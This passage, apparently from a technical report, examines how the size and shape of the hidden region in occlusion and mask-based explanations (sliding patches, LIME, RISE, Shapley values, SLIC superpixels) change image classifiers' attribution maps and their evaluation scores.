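# Choosing the region to perturb in occlusion and mask-based explanations

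## What occlusion and mask explanations measure

An image classifier gives a picture a score for each class it knows, such as "goldfish" or "tennis ball". Occlusion and mask-based methods explain one of these scores by hiding part of the picture, running the classifier again, and treating the change in the score as a measure of what the hidden part contributed. Repeating this for many parts produces an attribution map, a grid with one number per pixel, which software usually displays as a heatmap over the picture. Ras, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Deep Learning*, class these methods as perturbation-based, meaning that they compare a network's output for an input with its output for a modified copy. Many of them need only the classifier's inputs and outputs, so they can be used on a model whose internals are secret.

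The score does not determine how large the hidden part of a picture should be or what shape it should have. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 50,176 pixels. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) point out in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* that neighbouring pixels carry largely the same information. Hiding a single pixel therefore reveals little, and in practice the methods hide pixels in groups.

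### Sliding a patch across the image

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the classifier's output at each position. Their model was an eight-layer convolutional network trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. They wanted to know whether it located the object or only used the surroundings. In a picture of a dog with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square hid the dog's face, and "tennis ball" became the most probable label. In a picture of a car, the strongest feature map in the top convolutional layer responded to lettering on the car, but the class probability depended most on the wheel. Zeiler and Fergus took such drops as clear evidence that the model localised objects. They displayed three photographs, and their description of the test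 omits the square's size and step length, so nobody can reproduce the maps exactly.

This procedure is sliding-patch occlusion. To write it down, let $f(x)$ be the score of one class for the image $x$. A mask $m$ has the value 1 at every pixel to keep and 0 at every pixel to hide, and a second image $z$ supplies the replacement value, for instance uniform grey. If $m_i$ is the mask that hides a square of $p$ by $p$ pixels centred on position $i$, the score of that position is

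$$a_i = f(x) - f\big(m_i \odot x + (1-m_i) \odot z\big),$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Suppose that the original probability is 0.90 and that it falls to 0.25 with the dog's face covered: the face position scores 0.65. If covering the ball raises the probability to 0.94, the ball position scores −0.04, which marks the ball as evidence against "pomeranian". Zeiler and Fergus plotted the probability that remained at each position, so on their maps the important places are the low ones. The subtraction turns them into high ones. The output $f$ can also be a raw score from before the network converts its outputs to probabilities, and the numbers then have a different scale.

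The stride, $s$, is the distance between neighbouring positions. It is used to save computation, since each position requires one run of the network, as Fleuret notes in his lecture slides, *Visualizing the processing in the input*. On a square image of side $d$, a patch of side $p$ fits into $\lfloor (d-p)/s + 1 \rfloor$ positions along each side. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) used a stride of 3 in *SAM*, a study of how much attribution maps depend on their settings. For a patch of side 29 on a 224-pixel image, that stride gives 66 positions along each side and 4,356 runs in total, compared with 38,416 runs for a stride of 1.

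There are two conventions for converting patch scores to pixel scores. Bansal and colleagues assign each score to the centre of its patch, then enlarge the coarse grid to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring values. In the example above, no patch centre lies within 14 pixels of the border, so the enlargement also shifts scores slightly outward near the edges. The other convention gives each pixel the average score of all the patches that cover it. With a side of 29 and a stride of 3, roughly 93 patches cover each interior pixel, and a pixel beside the decisive feature picks up part of that feature's score because it shares patches with it. Under either convention, a pixel's score reflects the effect of removing 841 pixels together, so the map looks more detailed than the underlying measurement, and its appearance changes with patch size.

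### The region and its replacement

Every test of this kind involves two decisions: which pixels to alter together (the perturbed region) and what to put in their place (the replacement value). Grey and black are the traditional fillers. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a later variant of the Zeiler and Fergus test with random pixel values in the patch. Blücher and colleagues compared five options:

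- the average colour of the dataset
- content from a random training image
- a constant colour sampled from the image itself
- an older inpainting algorithm that extends the surrounding pixels inward
- a diffusion model that paints in plausible content

A poor filler produces an out-of-distribution input, an image unlike anything in the training data. The change in score then reflects both the loss of the hidden content and the network's response to an unusual image.

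The size and shape of the region, as well as the filler, affect how reliable the network's response is, so Blücher and colleagues object to the common habit of reducing the set-up to the filler alone. The two choices can also interact closely. In an example from *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018), a classifier may report a balloon when an oval piece of a photograph is restored onto a plain background. The outline of the region has become a feature, and it is visible only because the filler is plain. The rest of this report focuses on the choice of region and discusses the filler where it changes the effect of that choice.

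In sliding-patch occlusion, the user chooses the side length of a square patch. Other methods use an algorithm to outline the regions. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, first divides the image into superpixels, which are groups of adjacent pixels of similar colour. It greys out random sets of superpixels, records the model's score each time, and fits a linear model with one weight per superpixel, shared by all its pixels. Altered images closer to the original have more influence on the fit. The superpixel boundaries follow the colours in the image, but the user still chooses how many superpixels there are.

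RISE, the method of Petsiuk and colleagues, ignores the content of the picture. It draws a small random grid, 7 by 7 cells in their experiments, and keeps or hides each cell with equal probability. It then enlarges the grid with soft edges to slightly more than the size of the image and crops it at a random offset, so that cell boundaries fall in different places each time. On a 224-pixel image, one cell is about 32 pixels wide. The importance of a pixel $\lambda$ is the expected score over random masks $M$ that keep it:

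$$S(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,f(x \odot M) \mid M(\lambda) = 1\,].$$

Petsiuk and colleagues estimated this average from 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for another. They avoided masking single pixels independently because slight changes in pixel values can cause large, adversarial swings in the score, and because there are so many possible pixel masks that a good estimate needs far more samples. Both reasons favor coarse cells, but they don't determine that the grid should be 7 by 7.

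The remaining family learns the mask by optimisation. Meaningful perturbation (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017) searches for a small mask that lowers the class score, while extremal perturbation (2019) searches among smooth masks of a fixed area. The optimisation determines the mask's shape in both methods, but a person still has to choose how strongly to penalise mask size in the first and what area to use in the second.

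### Preservation and deletion

A deletion test removes a region and measures how much the score falls. A preservation test keeps only the region, replaces everything else, and checks whether the score stays high. The sliding patch is a deletion test. RISE is closer to a preservation test because it scores each pixel using the model's scores for masked images in which that pixel is visible, although about half of the rest of the image is visible too.

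The deletion and preservation tests agree when the contributions of regions add up, because removing a region from the full image then changes the score by the same amount as adding it to an empty one. Trained networks need not behave this way. Suppose a photograph shows two dogs and either one is enough for a full score of "dog". Deleting one dog changes nothing, so each dog scores zero, but preserving only one keeps the whole score, so each looks sufficient. The result also depends on the size of the region, since deleting one large enough to cover both dogs would produce the full drop. Now suppose the network recognises a car only when both the wheels and the body are visible. Deleting either part removes the whole score, but neither part produces any score when preserved alone.

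Named methods occupy both ends of this range. In the account by Blücher and colleagues, PredDiff removes one superpixel from the complete image, whereas ArchAttribute inserts one into a fully occluded image. Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, take a weighted average of the effect of adding the superpixel $i$ to every possible set $S$ of the others:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{s!\,(n-s-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

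Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ superpixels, $s$ is the number in $S$, and $v(S)$ is the logarithm of the class probability when only $S$ is visible. The sum has $2^{n-1}$ terms for each superpixel, so in practice programs estimate it from a sample of the terms. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, treat Shapley values as occlusion with a much broader set of patterns. This broader set handles redundancy and joint dependence better than a single deletion, but it still requires a division into superpixels chosen in advance.

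### Measuring maps without a correct answer

When two region sizes give different maps, there is no ground truth to show which is right. A photograph comes with a label, and sometimes an outline of the object, but not a record of which pixels determined a particular network's output. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) describes this lack of ground truth as inherent to the field and, as a partial substitute, introduces a dataset of synthetic images from which individual object parts can be removed cleanly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) goes further and argues that an attribution has meaning only relative to the assumptions behind it, including the set of perturbations. Researchers therefore rely on proxies, each of which measures a different property.

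**Structural similarity (SSIM)** compares two maps with each other. Within a small window of map $a$ and the same window of map $b$, it combines the means $\mu$, the variances $\sigma^2$ and the covariance $\sigma_{ab}$:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + c_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + c_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+c_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+c_2)}.$$

The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero, and the final score is the average over all windows. Identical maps score 1. Bansal and colleagues used SSIM to measure how much changing one setting alters a map. A high score means the map is stable, though it may be consistently wrong.

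**Localisation error** compares a map with a human annotation. Usually, software draws a box around the highest-scoring part of the map and counts an error if this box overlaps too little with the annotator's box. The overlap must commonly be at least half the area that the two boxes cover together.

**The pointing game** is more lenient and uses only the highest-scoring point. If that point is inside the annotated box, it is a hit. Accuracy is hits divided by hits plus misses, averaged over the object categories.

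Both annotation-based measures give higher scores to maps that highlight the object. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a car on a road. If the network answered "car" because of the road, a map that highlights the road is correct but still loses points. Using these measures therefore assumes that the network relies on the object itself, an assumption that Zeiler and Fergus used occlusion to test.

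**Deletion and insertion scores** test an explanation against the network's output instead of annotations. Deletion removes a fixed number of pixels at a time, most important first, and plots the class probability against the fraction removed. The score is the area under this curve, and a lower area is better because removing the important pixels should make the probability fall sharply early on. Insertion starts from a heavily blurred copy and restores the most important pixels first, so a higher area is better. Petsiuk and colleagues, who proposed both scores in this form, deliberately chose different fillers. Blur avoids sharp artificial edges during insertion, but it doesn't delete small regions well because a good classifier can often fill in the missing detail from the surroundings. For deletion they therefore set pixels to a constant.

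"RISE: Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation of Black-box Models" reports that, for ResNet-50 on the ImageNet validation images, RISE had a deletion score of 0.108 and an insertion score of 0.727, compared with 0.122 and 0.694 for LIME and 0.142 and 0.662 for a sliding patch. The sliding patch was tested only with a side of 64 pixels and a stride of 8, and another patch size might have scored better or worse.

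**Symmetric relevance gain (SRG)** combines two removal orders. Let MIF be the area under the curve when the most influential pixels or superpixels go first, and LIF the area when the least influential go first. Blücher and colleagues define

$$\mathrm{SRG} = \mathrm{LIF} - \mathrm{MIF}.$$

Their reason is that the area $B$ for a random order depends heavily on the filler and the size of the regions. The largest possible gain over this baseline is $B$ for MIF and $1-B$ for LIF, so a set-up that allows a large gain for one allows only a small gain for the other. Adding the two gains cancels $B$, since $(B - \mathrm{MIF}) + (\mathrm{LIF} - B) = \mathrm{LIF} - \mathrm{MIF}$. A random map scores 0 on average, and the theoretical maximum is 1.

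The LIF sequence restores the most important pixels first when run backwards, so *Back to the Baseline* (2025) writes SRG as insertion minus deletion. This equality holds only if insertion and deletion use the same filler. *RISE* uses different fillers for the two, so subtracting its deletion score from its insertion score would not give a proper SRG. The number of removal steps is also a free choice. *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (2024) uses ten equal steps and fills removed pixels with the image's mean pixel value.

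Blücher and colleagues ranked the same explanation methods under 40 combinations of filler, number of superpixels and network. They obtained 17 different rankings with MIF, 23 with LIF and 7 with SRG. However, *Back to the Baseline* found that SRG rankings still change with the filler. In a separate comparison with 25 superpixels per image, Shapley values reached an SRG of 0.47, PredDiff 0.33 and ArchAttribute 0.25, all using the same inpainting filler as the test. The SRG for Shapley values dropped to 0.40 when Blücher and colleagues computed them with the dataset's average colour instead.

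## How the size of an occluding patch changes the map

A sliding square patch has one size setting, its side length $p$. Some effects of changing $p$ are geometric and would occur with any image and any network. The rest depend on how the network combines evidence from different parts of the image.

### A model that adds up its pixels

Take the simplest possible classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of pixel values, $f(x) = b + \sum_j w_j x_j$. Replacing pixel $j$ with a fixed filler $z_j$ lowers the score by $c_j = w_j(x_j - z_j)$. That number is the pixel's true contribution, relative to the filler. A patch $P_i$ centred on pixel $i$ replaces all of its pixels at once, so its score is

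$$a_i = \sum_{j \in P_i} c_j.$$

With a stride of 1 and each score placed at the centre of its patch, the map is therefore a blurred version of the grid of true contributions, where each entry is the sum of the true contributions in the $p$ by $p$ window around it.

If an object $k$ pixels wide holds all the contributions and they are all positive, a patch $p$ pixels wide scores above zero whenever it overlaps the object. The patch's centre can lie up to $(p-1)/2$ pixels outside the object on either side, so the object appears $k + p - 1$ pixels wide on the map. An object 19 pixels wide appears 23 pixels wide under a patch of 5, 47 under a patch of 29, and 71 under a patch of 53, where it takes up about 14 times its real area.

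Cutting off the faint edges of the map doesn't always recover the object's true width. If the contributions are uniform, the map's values along a row through the middle of the object rise linearly, stay flat for $|k-p|+1$ pixels, and then fall. The width at half the peak height is roughly the larger of $k$ and $p$. An object wider than the patch therefore appears at about its true width, but the 19-pixel object still looks 53 pixels wide under a 53-pixel patch.

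Because each value in the map sums the contributions under the patch, a large patch can also merge nearby details or cancel them out. Two details with 20 blank pixels between them appear as separate blobs only if the patch is at most 20 pixels wide. If one detail raises the class score by 3 points and its neighbour lowers it by 3 points, a patch that covers both scores 0, and the map looks empty there even though both details strongly affect the class score.

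Software can widen the blobs further. Giving each pixel the average score of all the patches that cover it, instead of assigning each patch's score to its centre pixel, applies the window a second time. The 19-pixel object then spreads over 19 + 2 × 52 = 123 pixels, more than half the width of a 224-pixel image. Stretching a coarse grid of scores to full size also distorts the map. With a patch of 53 and a stride of 3, there are 58 positions per side, and stretching increases their spacing from 3 pixels to about 3.9, so a 71-pixel blob becomes a little over 90 pixels wide.

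For this model, small patches are better. A one-pixel patch gives the exact contributions, and the map for any larger patch can be computed by adding them up. Practitioners use larger patches because real networks do not behave like this.

### Cues that overlap and cues that combine

For a non-linear model, divide the picture into parts and let $N$ be the set of all of them. As in the Shapley formula, $v(S)$ is the model's score when only the parts in $S$ are visible, though here it can be any score. The interaction term of a group $T$ is

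$$I(T) = \sum_{L \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|L|}\, v(L).$$

For a single part $A$, this is the score that $A$ adds to an empty picture. For a pair, it is $v(AB) - v(A) - v(B) + v(\varnothing)$, the amount by which the two together exceed the sum of what each adds alone. The definition inverts neatly: $v(S)$ equals the sum of $I(T)$ over all groups $T$ inside $S$. Hiding a region $S$ leaves only the groups that lie wholly outside it, so the drop in the score is

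$$v(N) - v(N \setminus S) = \sum_{T \cap S \neq \varnothing} I(T).$$

A patch receives full credit for every interaction that involves any of its pixels, even if the interaction also involves pixels outside the patch. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) proves that patch occlusion can also give a pixel credit for an interaction that doesn't involve it. For example, a piece of wall in the same patch as a dog's ear receives credit for the combination of ear and eye.

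The table shows the consequences using an example with two cues, giving the interaction terms and the resulting drops in score for three models. Each model scores 1 when both cues are visible and 0 when neither is.

| How the model uses cues A and B | $I(A)$ | $I(B)$ | $I(AB)$ | Drop, A hidden | Drop, B hidden | Drop, both hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It adds them up | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
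| Either one is enough | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| It needs both | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A patch that covers both cues gives a drop of 1 in every row, so it doesn't distinguish the three models. Patches that cover one cue at a time do, but their drops don't always add up to the score being explained, which is 1 in each case. They add up to 0 for the redundant model, as with the two dogs earlier, and to 2 for the model that needs both cues, as with the car.

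Patch size also changes the position of the blob. Suppose two cues, each 20 pixels wide, sit side by side with a 10-pixel gap, and a cue fails only when the patch hides it completely. If the model needs only one of the cues, a patch narrower than 50 pixels scores 0 everywhere. A 53-pixel patch covers both cues at four horizontal positions, all centred in the gap, so the map marks a strip of background four pixels wide and leaves both cues blank. If the model needs both cues, the same patch scores 1 across a 64-pixel strip that includes the cues, the gap and 7 pixels on either side.

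The drop formula also provides a check that needs only a few more runs. Cut the large patch $S$ into small tiles, measure the drop for each tile alone, and subtract the sum of these drops from the drop for the whole patch:

$$\Delta(S) - \sum_{i \in S} \Delta(i) = -\sum_{|T \cap S| \geq 2} \big(|T \cap S| - 1\big)\, I(T).$$

Interactions with only one member inside the patch cancel. The result is 0 for the additive model in the table, +1 for the redundant one and −1 for the one that needs both. A result near 0 is consistent with a larger patch only blurring the map, but it can also occur when positive and negative interactions offset each other. A result far from 0 shows that the patch size changes which evidence appears in the map.

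Even when a network adds up evidence linearly in its raw score, a map based on probabilities responds to that evidence non-linearly. In a two-class model, a probability of 0.998 corresponds to a raw-score lead of about 6.2. A patch that hides a third of this lead lowers the probability by only 0.014, while hiding two thirds lowers it by 0.11 and hiding all of it lowers it by 0.5. The first third hidden therefore appears about 28 times less important than the last, because the probability changes little when it is close to 1.

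The window-sum result assumes that the replacement value $z_j$ is the same for every patch, but with realistic fillers it also depends on patch size. An inpainting model predicts the hidden content from the surroundings, so if the patch covers a single pixel, the prediction is almost the original value. If a pixel has brightness 200 and the model fills it with 198, its measured contribution is $2w_j$. If the patch hides the whole object, the model might fill the same pixel with the background's brightness of 60, and the contribution becomes $140w_j$.

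Yi, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers*, say they hide patches rather than single pixels because a region scores high only if it is both relevant to the class and hard to predict, and single pixels are very easy to predict. They hide squares of 8 by 8 pixels and train a network to fill each one from the surrounding 24 by 24 pixels. Inside an object much wider than 24 pixels, those surroundings contain only the object, so the network may well fill the patch with more of it. Yi and colleagues chose 8 because it gave maps that were easy to understand. They say the most attractive size differs from image to image and advise users to try several, depending on the size of the object.

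### Tennis balls and photographs

Bansal and colleagues tested how patch size relates to object size. They placed a tennis ball, 19 pixels wide in one picture and 84 in another, on an empty 224-pixel background and ran sliding-patch occlusion with patches of 5, 17, 29, 41 and 53 pixels. For the small ball, the marked square grew with the patch and became larger than the ball, as the window sum predicts. For the large ball, the maps for patches of 5, 17 and 29 pixels were blank.

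The map for the large ball is blank under a 29-pixel patch, although the additive model predicts a blob 112 pixels wide. Redundancy explains the blank map, since most of the ball stays visible and the visible part is enough for the classifier. A 29-pixel patch covers at most about 15% of the ball's area, a 41-pixel patch about 30%, and a 53-pixel patch about half. For this ball and this classifier, the patch has to hide more than some threshold between 15% and 30% of the ball before the map shows anything. A user who saw only the blank maps could conclude that the classifier ignores the ball.

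Both pictures are artificial, so they can't show how much the patch size matters for ordinary photographs. To measure that, Bansal and colleagues randomly drew 1,735 ImageNet validation images from those that all four of their classifiers label correctly. Two of the classifiers are standard convolutional networks, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. The other two are robust versions of these networks, trained to withstand small adversarial changes to the pixels. This training lowers their ImageNet accuracy to 51% and 56%, from 69% and 76% for the standard versions.

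Bansal and colleagues tested a wide and a narrow range of patch sizes. In the wide range, they compared the map for a 29-pixel patch with the maps for patches of 5, 17, 41 and 53 pixels, sizes that span those in earlier publications. In the narrow range, they compared the map for a 53-pixel patch with the maps for patches of 52 and 54 pixels. They measured the similarity of the maps with SSIM and also scored every map for localisation, insertion and deletion. In the table below, the number after ± is the standard deviation of each image's localisation error across patch sizes, averaged over all images.

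| Classifier | SSIM, 52–54 pixels | SSIM, 5–53 pixels | Localisation error, 52–54 pixels | Localisation error, 5–53 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.35 ± 0.09 | 0.34 ± 0.22 |
| GoogLeNet, robust | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.35 ± 0.04 | 0.33 ± 0.17 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.46 ± 0.12 | 0.42 ± 0.28 |
| ResNet-50, robust | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.37 ± 0.07 | 0.35 ± 0.21 |

The maps change a great deal across the wide range of patch sizes. Sliding-patch occlusion was more sensitive to its patch size than two other methods in the study, SmoothGrad and meaningful perturbation, were to their own settings. In a picture of a burning match, the region of positive evidence around the flame grew steadily with the patch. In a photograph mostly filled by a white fence, even a patch of 53 caused no noticeable drop, and the map stayed almost empty at every size, as it did for the large ball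 in the artificial image.

The standard ResNet-50's high SSIM of 0.82 may be partly an artefact. Two blank maps are nearly identical and score close to 1, so a network whose output barely changes under small patches can look stable only because its maps are nearly blank. Robust training did not consistently increase similarity over the wide range. Bansal and colleagues suggest that it protects a network against changes to individual pixels but not against missing patches.

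In the narrow range, changing the patch size by one pixel left the maps nearly the same but altered their localisation scores considerably. Bansal and colleagues report a standard deviation of about 10% of the mean error, but their detailed results give larger ratios. For the two standard networks, the deviations are 0.093 on a mean of 0.352 and 0.118 on a mean of 0.465, about a quarter of the mean in each case. For the robust networks, the ratios are 12% and 18%. The 10% figure matches the standard networks' deviations expressed in percentage points.

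If each image counts as a hit or a miss, deviations of this size mean that between one in six and one in four images switched from one to the other when the patch size changed by one pixel. These switches reflect how localisation is scored at least as much as how occlusion behaves, because a slight change in the map can join or separate two blobs and abruptly change the box around them. The grid also contributes. At a stride of 3, patches of 52 and 53 pixels have 58 positions per side but a 54-pixel patch has only 57, so the stretched map shifts slightly.

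This variation nearly disappears in averages over the whole dataset, so someone who tuned the patch size on the average would see almost no reason to care about it. GoogLeNet's mean localisation error is 0.35 in the narrow range and 0.34 in the wide one, although a typical image's error varies by 0.22 across the wide range.

Which patch sizes work best also depends on which of the three accuracy scores is used. For the standard ResNet-50, patches of 52 to 54 pixels have a mean insertion score of 0.60, compared with 0.48 over the whole range of sizes, so large patches do better on insertion. They do worse on deletion, where lower is better, scoring 0.26 compared with 0.23 over the whole range. Localisation error is also slightly worse with large patches, and GoogLeNet shows the same pattern on all three scores. The difference of 0.11 in insertion is bigger than the 0.065 by which RISE beat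 a sliding patch of 64 pixels in the comparison by Petsiuk and colleagues, though the numbers are not strictly comparable because the two studies start insertion from different images. Still, a gap of 0.065 between two methods is weak evidence that one is better until someone has tested other patch sizes.

### Patch sizes picked by eye

Most published patch sizes rest on much less evidence. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced a method that builds a heatmap from a network's last convolutional layer and its gradients, and used occlusion for comparison. An appendix shows occlusion maps for the class "tiger cat" in a picture of a cat and a dog, made with patches of 10, 15, 25, 35, 45 and 90 pixels. The largest patch hides 81 times as many pixels as the smallest. They chose 35 as a good trade-off between sharp results and a smooth appearance. Both criteria concern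 how the map looks, and a wide patch produces a smooth map whether or not that map reflects the network.

Selvaraju and colleagues also used occlusion maps as the reference to support a central claim of their paper, that Grad-CAM is faithful to the network. They computed the rank correlation between occlusion maps and the maps of several faster methods over 2,510 photographs. Grad-CAM reached 0.254 and a sharper variant 0.261, while the three competing methods scored between 0.168 and 0.220. A Grad-CAM map has only 14 by 14 cells, each about 16 pixels wide on a 224-pixel image. A large patch blurs the occlusion map, which is then likely to resemble a coarse map like Grad-CAM's more than a finely detailed one, so the patch size could affect the ranking. They give the correlations for one set of occlusion maps and don't report whether the ranking holds at other patch sizes.

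*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues, 2017) compares occlusion maps of one image at several patch sizes. Only the larger patches produced maps that focused on the main subject. The paper attributes this to the network's non-linearity, which makes the result depend strongly on how many features are removed together. In the additive model, the map from a small patch would also have focused on the subject, and more sharply, so the observation points to redundancy among neighbouring pixels. The rest of the study nonetheless uses occlusion that removes one feature at a time, although redundancy conceals the most about which pixels matter at that setting.

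*Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues, 2019) cites that work for the claim that patches give better results than single pixels. It also explains that a network still recognises an object with one pixel missing, so in theory one would have to remove every possible combination of pixels, which is impractical. Restricting the search to squares makes it feasible, but it still takes a lot of computation. A 224-pixel image contains about 3.8 million squares of all sizes and positions, roughly 870 times the number of runs needed for a single map with a patch of 29 and a stride of 3.

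A larger patch not only blurs the map but also puts more unnatural content into the picture. Prediction difference analysis, which Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues published in 2017, fills each hidden patch with random samples from a Gaussian distribution. Yi and colleagues applied that filler to a photograph of a ptarmigan, which the network had identified with a probability of 0.44. Filling part of the bird lowered the probability to 0.19, but filling part of the background lowered it to 0.16. They conclude that the network was reacting to the strange filler, although the usual reading would be that the background mattered more than the bird. So when a map suddenly shows strong scores at a larger patch size, one can't tell from the scores alone whether the patch has at last covered all the redundant evidence or has damaged the picture enough to disrupt the prediction.

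The spill around an object also matters more on a coarser grid. Reaching 2 pixels too far is trivial on a map 224 pixels wide, but one extra cell on a 7-by-7 map is a seventh of its width. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) tests attribution methods on pictures made of several smaller images, and applies occlusion to a network's internal layers as well as its input. In one setting, localisation fell slightly at later layers because the occluding squares overlapped the neighbouring images by a larger share of the map, but in another, called GridPG, localisation improved with depth.

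### A case where size mattered less

When John, Balasubramanian and Jawahar (2021) enlarged the occluding squares in their face recognition study, *Canonical Saliency Maps*, the map became fuzzier but its general pattern stayed the same. Their method occludes small squares centred on points of a three-dimensional face model fitted to each photograph. It then transfers the resulting drops in score to a standard frontal face, where each pixel receives the average score of the squares that covered it. They chose squares of 15 by 15 pixels to balance resolution and computing time.

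The additive model predicts that a larger patch will only blur the map, and there are two reasons to expect maps of faces to come closer to this prediction. Each photograph contains one face, centred and at a similar scale, so a given patch covers about the same share of an eye or a nose every time. The networks also have to separate very similar inputs, so they have less surplus evidence than a classifier that has to recognise a large fence. John and colleagues did not test either explanation.

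John and colleagues' evidence is weak because they compared maps of only one input image and judged them by eye. They also say that the method is informative at any patch size, but one of their findings suggests a limit. A network trained to classify gender relied mostly on the corners of the eyes, which they traced to eye make-up in its training photographs of celebrities. A patch wide enough to hide the eye and eyebrow together would still have shown the general pattern, but it would have obscured the detail that led them to the make-up.

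### Newer networks and other data

The interaction formulas hold for any model because they use only inputs and outputs, but the window sum is exact only for a model that adds up its pixels. The measured numbers may not carry over to other networks. Bansal and colleagues, Selvaraju and colleagues, and John and colleagues all made their comparisons on convolutional networks designed in 2014 and 2015, and how much of an object a patch must hide before the score changes depends on the network. A network that has learned to use more cues per object should need larger patches.

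*DECAF* (You, 2026) shows that hiding parts of an image in patches still triggers classifier responses caused by the patches themselves. It audited 72 image classifiers, including the transformers Swin-T and ViT-B/16, using pairs of pictures with the same object and different backgrounds. Each test started from a common blurred image, revealed both pictures step by step, and recorded the difference between their scores along the way. One route gradually blended in the whole image, and the other uncovered it region by region, with the same start and end.

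The region-by-region route produced about 1.8 times as much total response as the smooth blend, but the part of the response that agreed with the final difference hardly changed. Where the two finished pictures gave nearly equal scores, the response along the way more than quadrupled. The models' rankings by total response also differed greatly between the two routes, with rank correlations of 0.17 and 0.26. This audit compares patches with a smooth blend, not one patch size with another, so it bears on size only indirectly. It shows, however, that much of a current model's reaction to a patchy picture may have little to do with what the patches finally reveal or hide.

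Transformers also divide the image into a grid of their own, which in ViT-B/16 consists of separate tiles of 16 by 16 pixels. A patch 29 pixels wide touches four, six or nine of these tiles, depending on where it lands, so two neighbouring positions can affect quite different numbers of tiles. Anyone comparing patch sizes on such a model would have to separate this effect from that of size, for example by using only patch widths that are multiples of 16 and aligning the patches with the tiles.

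Researchers outside vision choose the size of the occluded region in much the same way. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) applies occlusion to brain recordings from a study of depression. It sets windows of 50 time steps to zero and moves them 25 steps at a time along each electrode's signal. The researchers describe 50 steps as a compromise, because a window that is too long hides local patterns and one that is too short fails to disturb features spread over time. The tennis ball example showed the same two failures. Whether a window is too long depends on the duration of a pattern that the researchers were using occlusion to find.

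## How the shape of the region changes the map

Two regions of equal area can hide very different things. A 32 by 32 pixel square over a narrow river hides a little water and a lot of both banks, whereas a 1,024-pixel region that follows the river hides only water. Choosing a shape therefore means guessing, before the network runs, where one piece of evidence ends and the next begins, and that guess affects the map.

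### Where the edges fall

The edges of a sliding square depend only on its side length and position, not on the picture's contents. Overlapping the squares helps a little, since an edge that cuts through an ear at one position may miss it at the next. But each test still hides whatever happens to lie inside the square.

Superpixels take their edges from the picture. SLIC, an algorithm that Achanta and colleagues published in 2012, forms them in a loop:

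1. The user chooses a number of superpixels, and SLIC spreads that many centres evenly over the image. With 49 centres on a 224-pixel image, neighbouring centres start 32 pixels apart.
2. SLIC assigns each pixel to the closest centre nearby, counting differences in colour as well as in position.
3. It moves each centre to the average colour and position of its pixels.
4. It repeats the assigning and moving until the centres settle, then attaches stray fragments to a neighbouring superpixel.

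The distance between a pixel and a centre is

$$D = \sqrt{d_c^2 + \kappa^2\,(d_s/S)^2},$$

where $d_c$ is the difference in colour, $d_s$ the distance in pixels, $S$ the initial spacing of the centres and $\kappa$ a setting called compactness. Suppose a pixel lies 16 pixels from centre A with a colour difference of 12, and 24 pixels from centre B with a colour difference of 3. At $\kappa = 10$ and $S = 32$, the distances are 13.0 and 8.1, so the pixel joins B although A is nearer. At $\kappa = 40$ they are 23.3 and 30.1, and the pixel joins A. Low compactness gives ragged regions that hug the colour edges, and high compactness gives regions close to squares. So a person who leaves the outlines to SLIC still sets two numbers, one for the size of the regions and one for how far they may depart from squares.

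Superpixels tend to end where the colour changes, so hiding them makes sense if the network's evidence ends there too. A tennis ball on an empty background probably fits. A zebra may not, because SLIC can separate the black stripes from the white ones, and the network may depend on the pattern they form together.

RISE masks have no firm edges. Petsiuk and colleagues enlarge the 7 by 7 grid to 256 by 256 pixels before cropping it, so each cell is about 37 pixels wide rather than the nominal 32. The enlargement blends neighbouring values, so the mask falls linearly from 1 at the centre of a kept cell to 0 at the centre of a hidden neighbour. A pixel halfway between the two keeps half its brightness, and a hidden cell with visible neighbours is completely dark only at its centre.

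*Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that a pixel's RISE score equals the plain average defined earlier if one ignores these in-between values. With soft masks, the score is a weighted mean, in which a mask that half-keeps the pixel counts half as much as one that keeps it fully. *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models* (2020) gives the intuition for soft masks, which is that importance comes in degrees and a pixel close to an important one is often important too.

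For a model that adds up its pixels, this intuition amounts to a blur whose width one can calculate. Let $c_j$ be the contribution of pixel $j$ as before, with zero as the replacement value, and let each cell stay visible with probability $p$. Away from the image border, the score of pixel $\lambda$ is then

$$S(\lambda) = \bar f + (1-p)\sum_j c_j\,K(\lambda, j),$$

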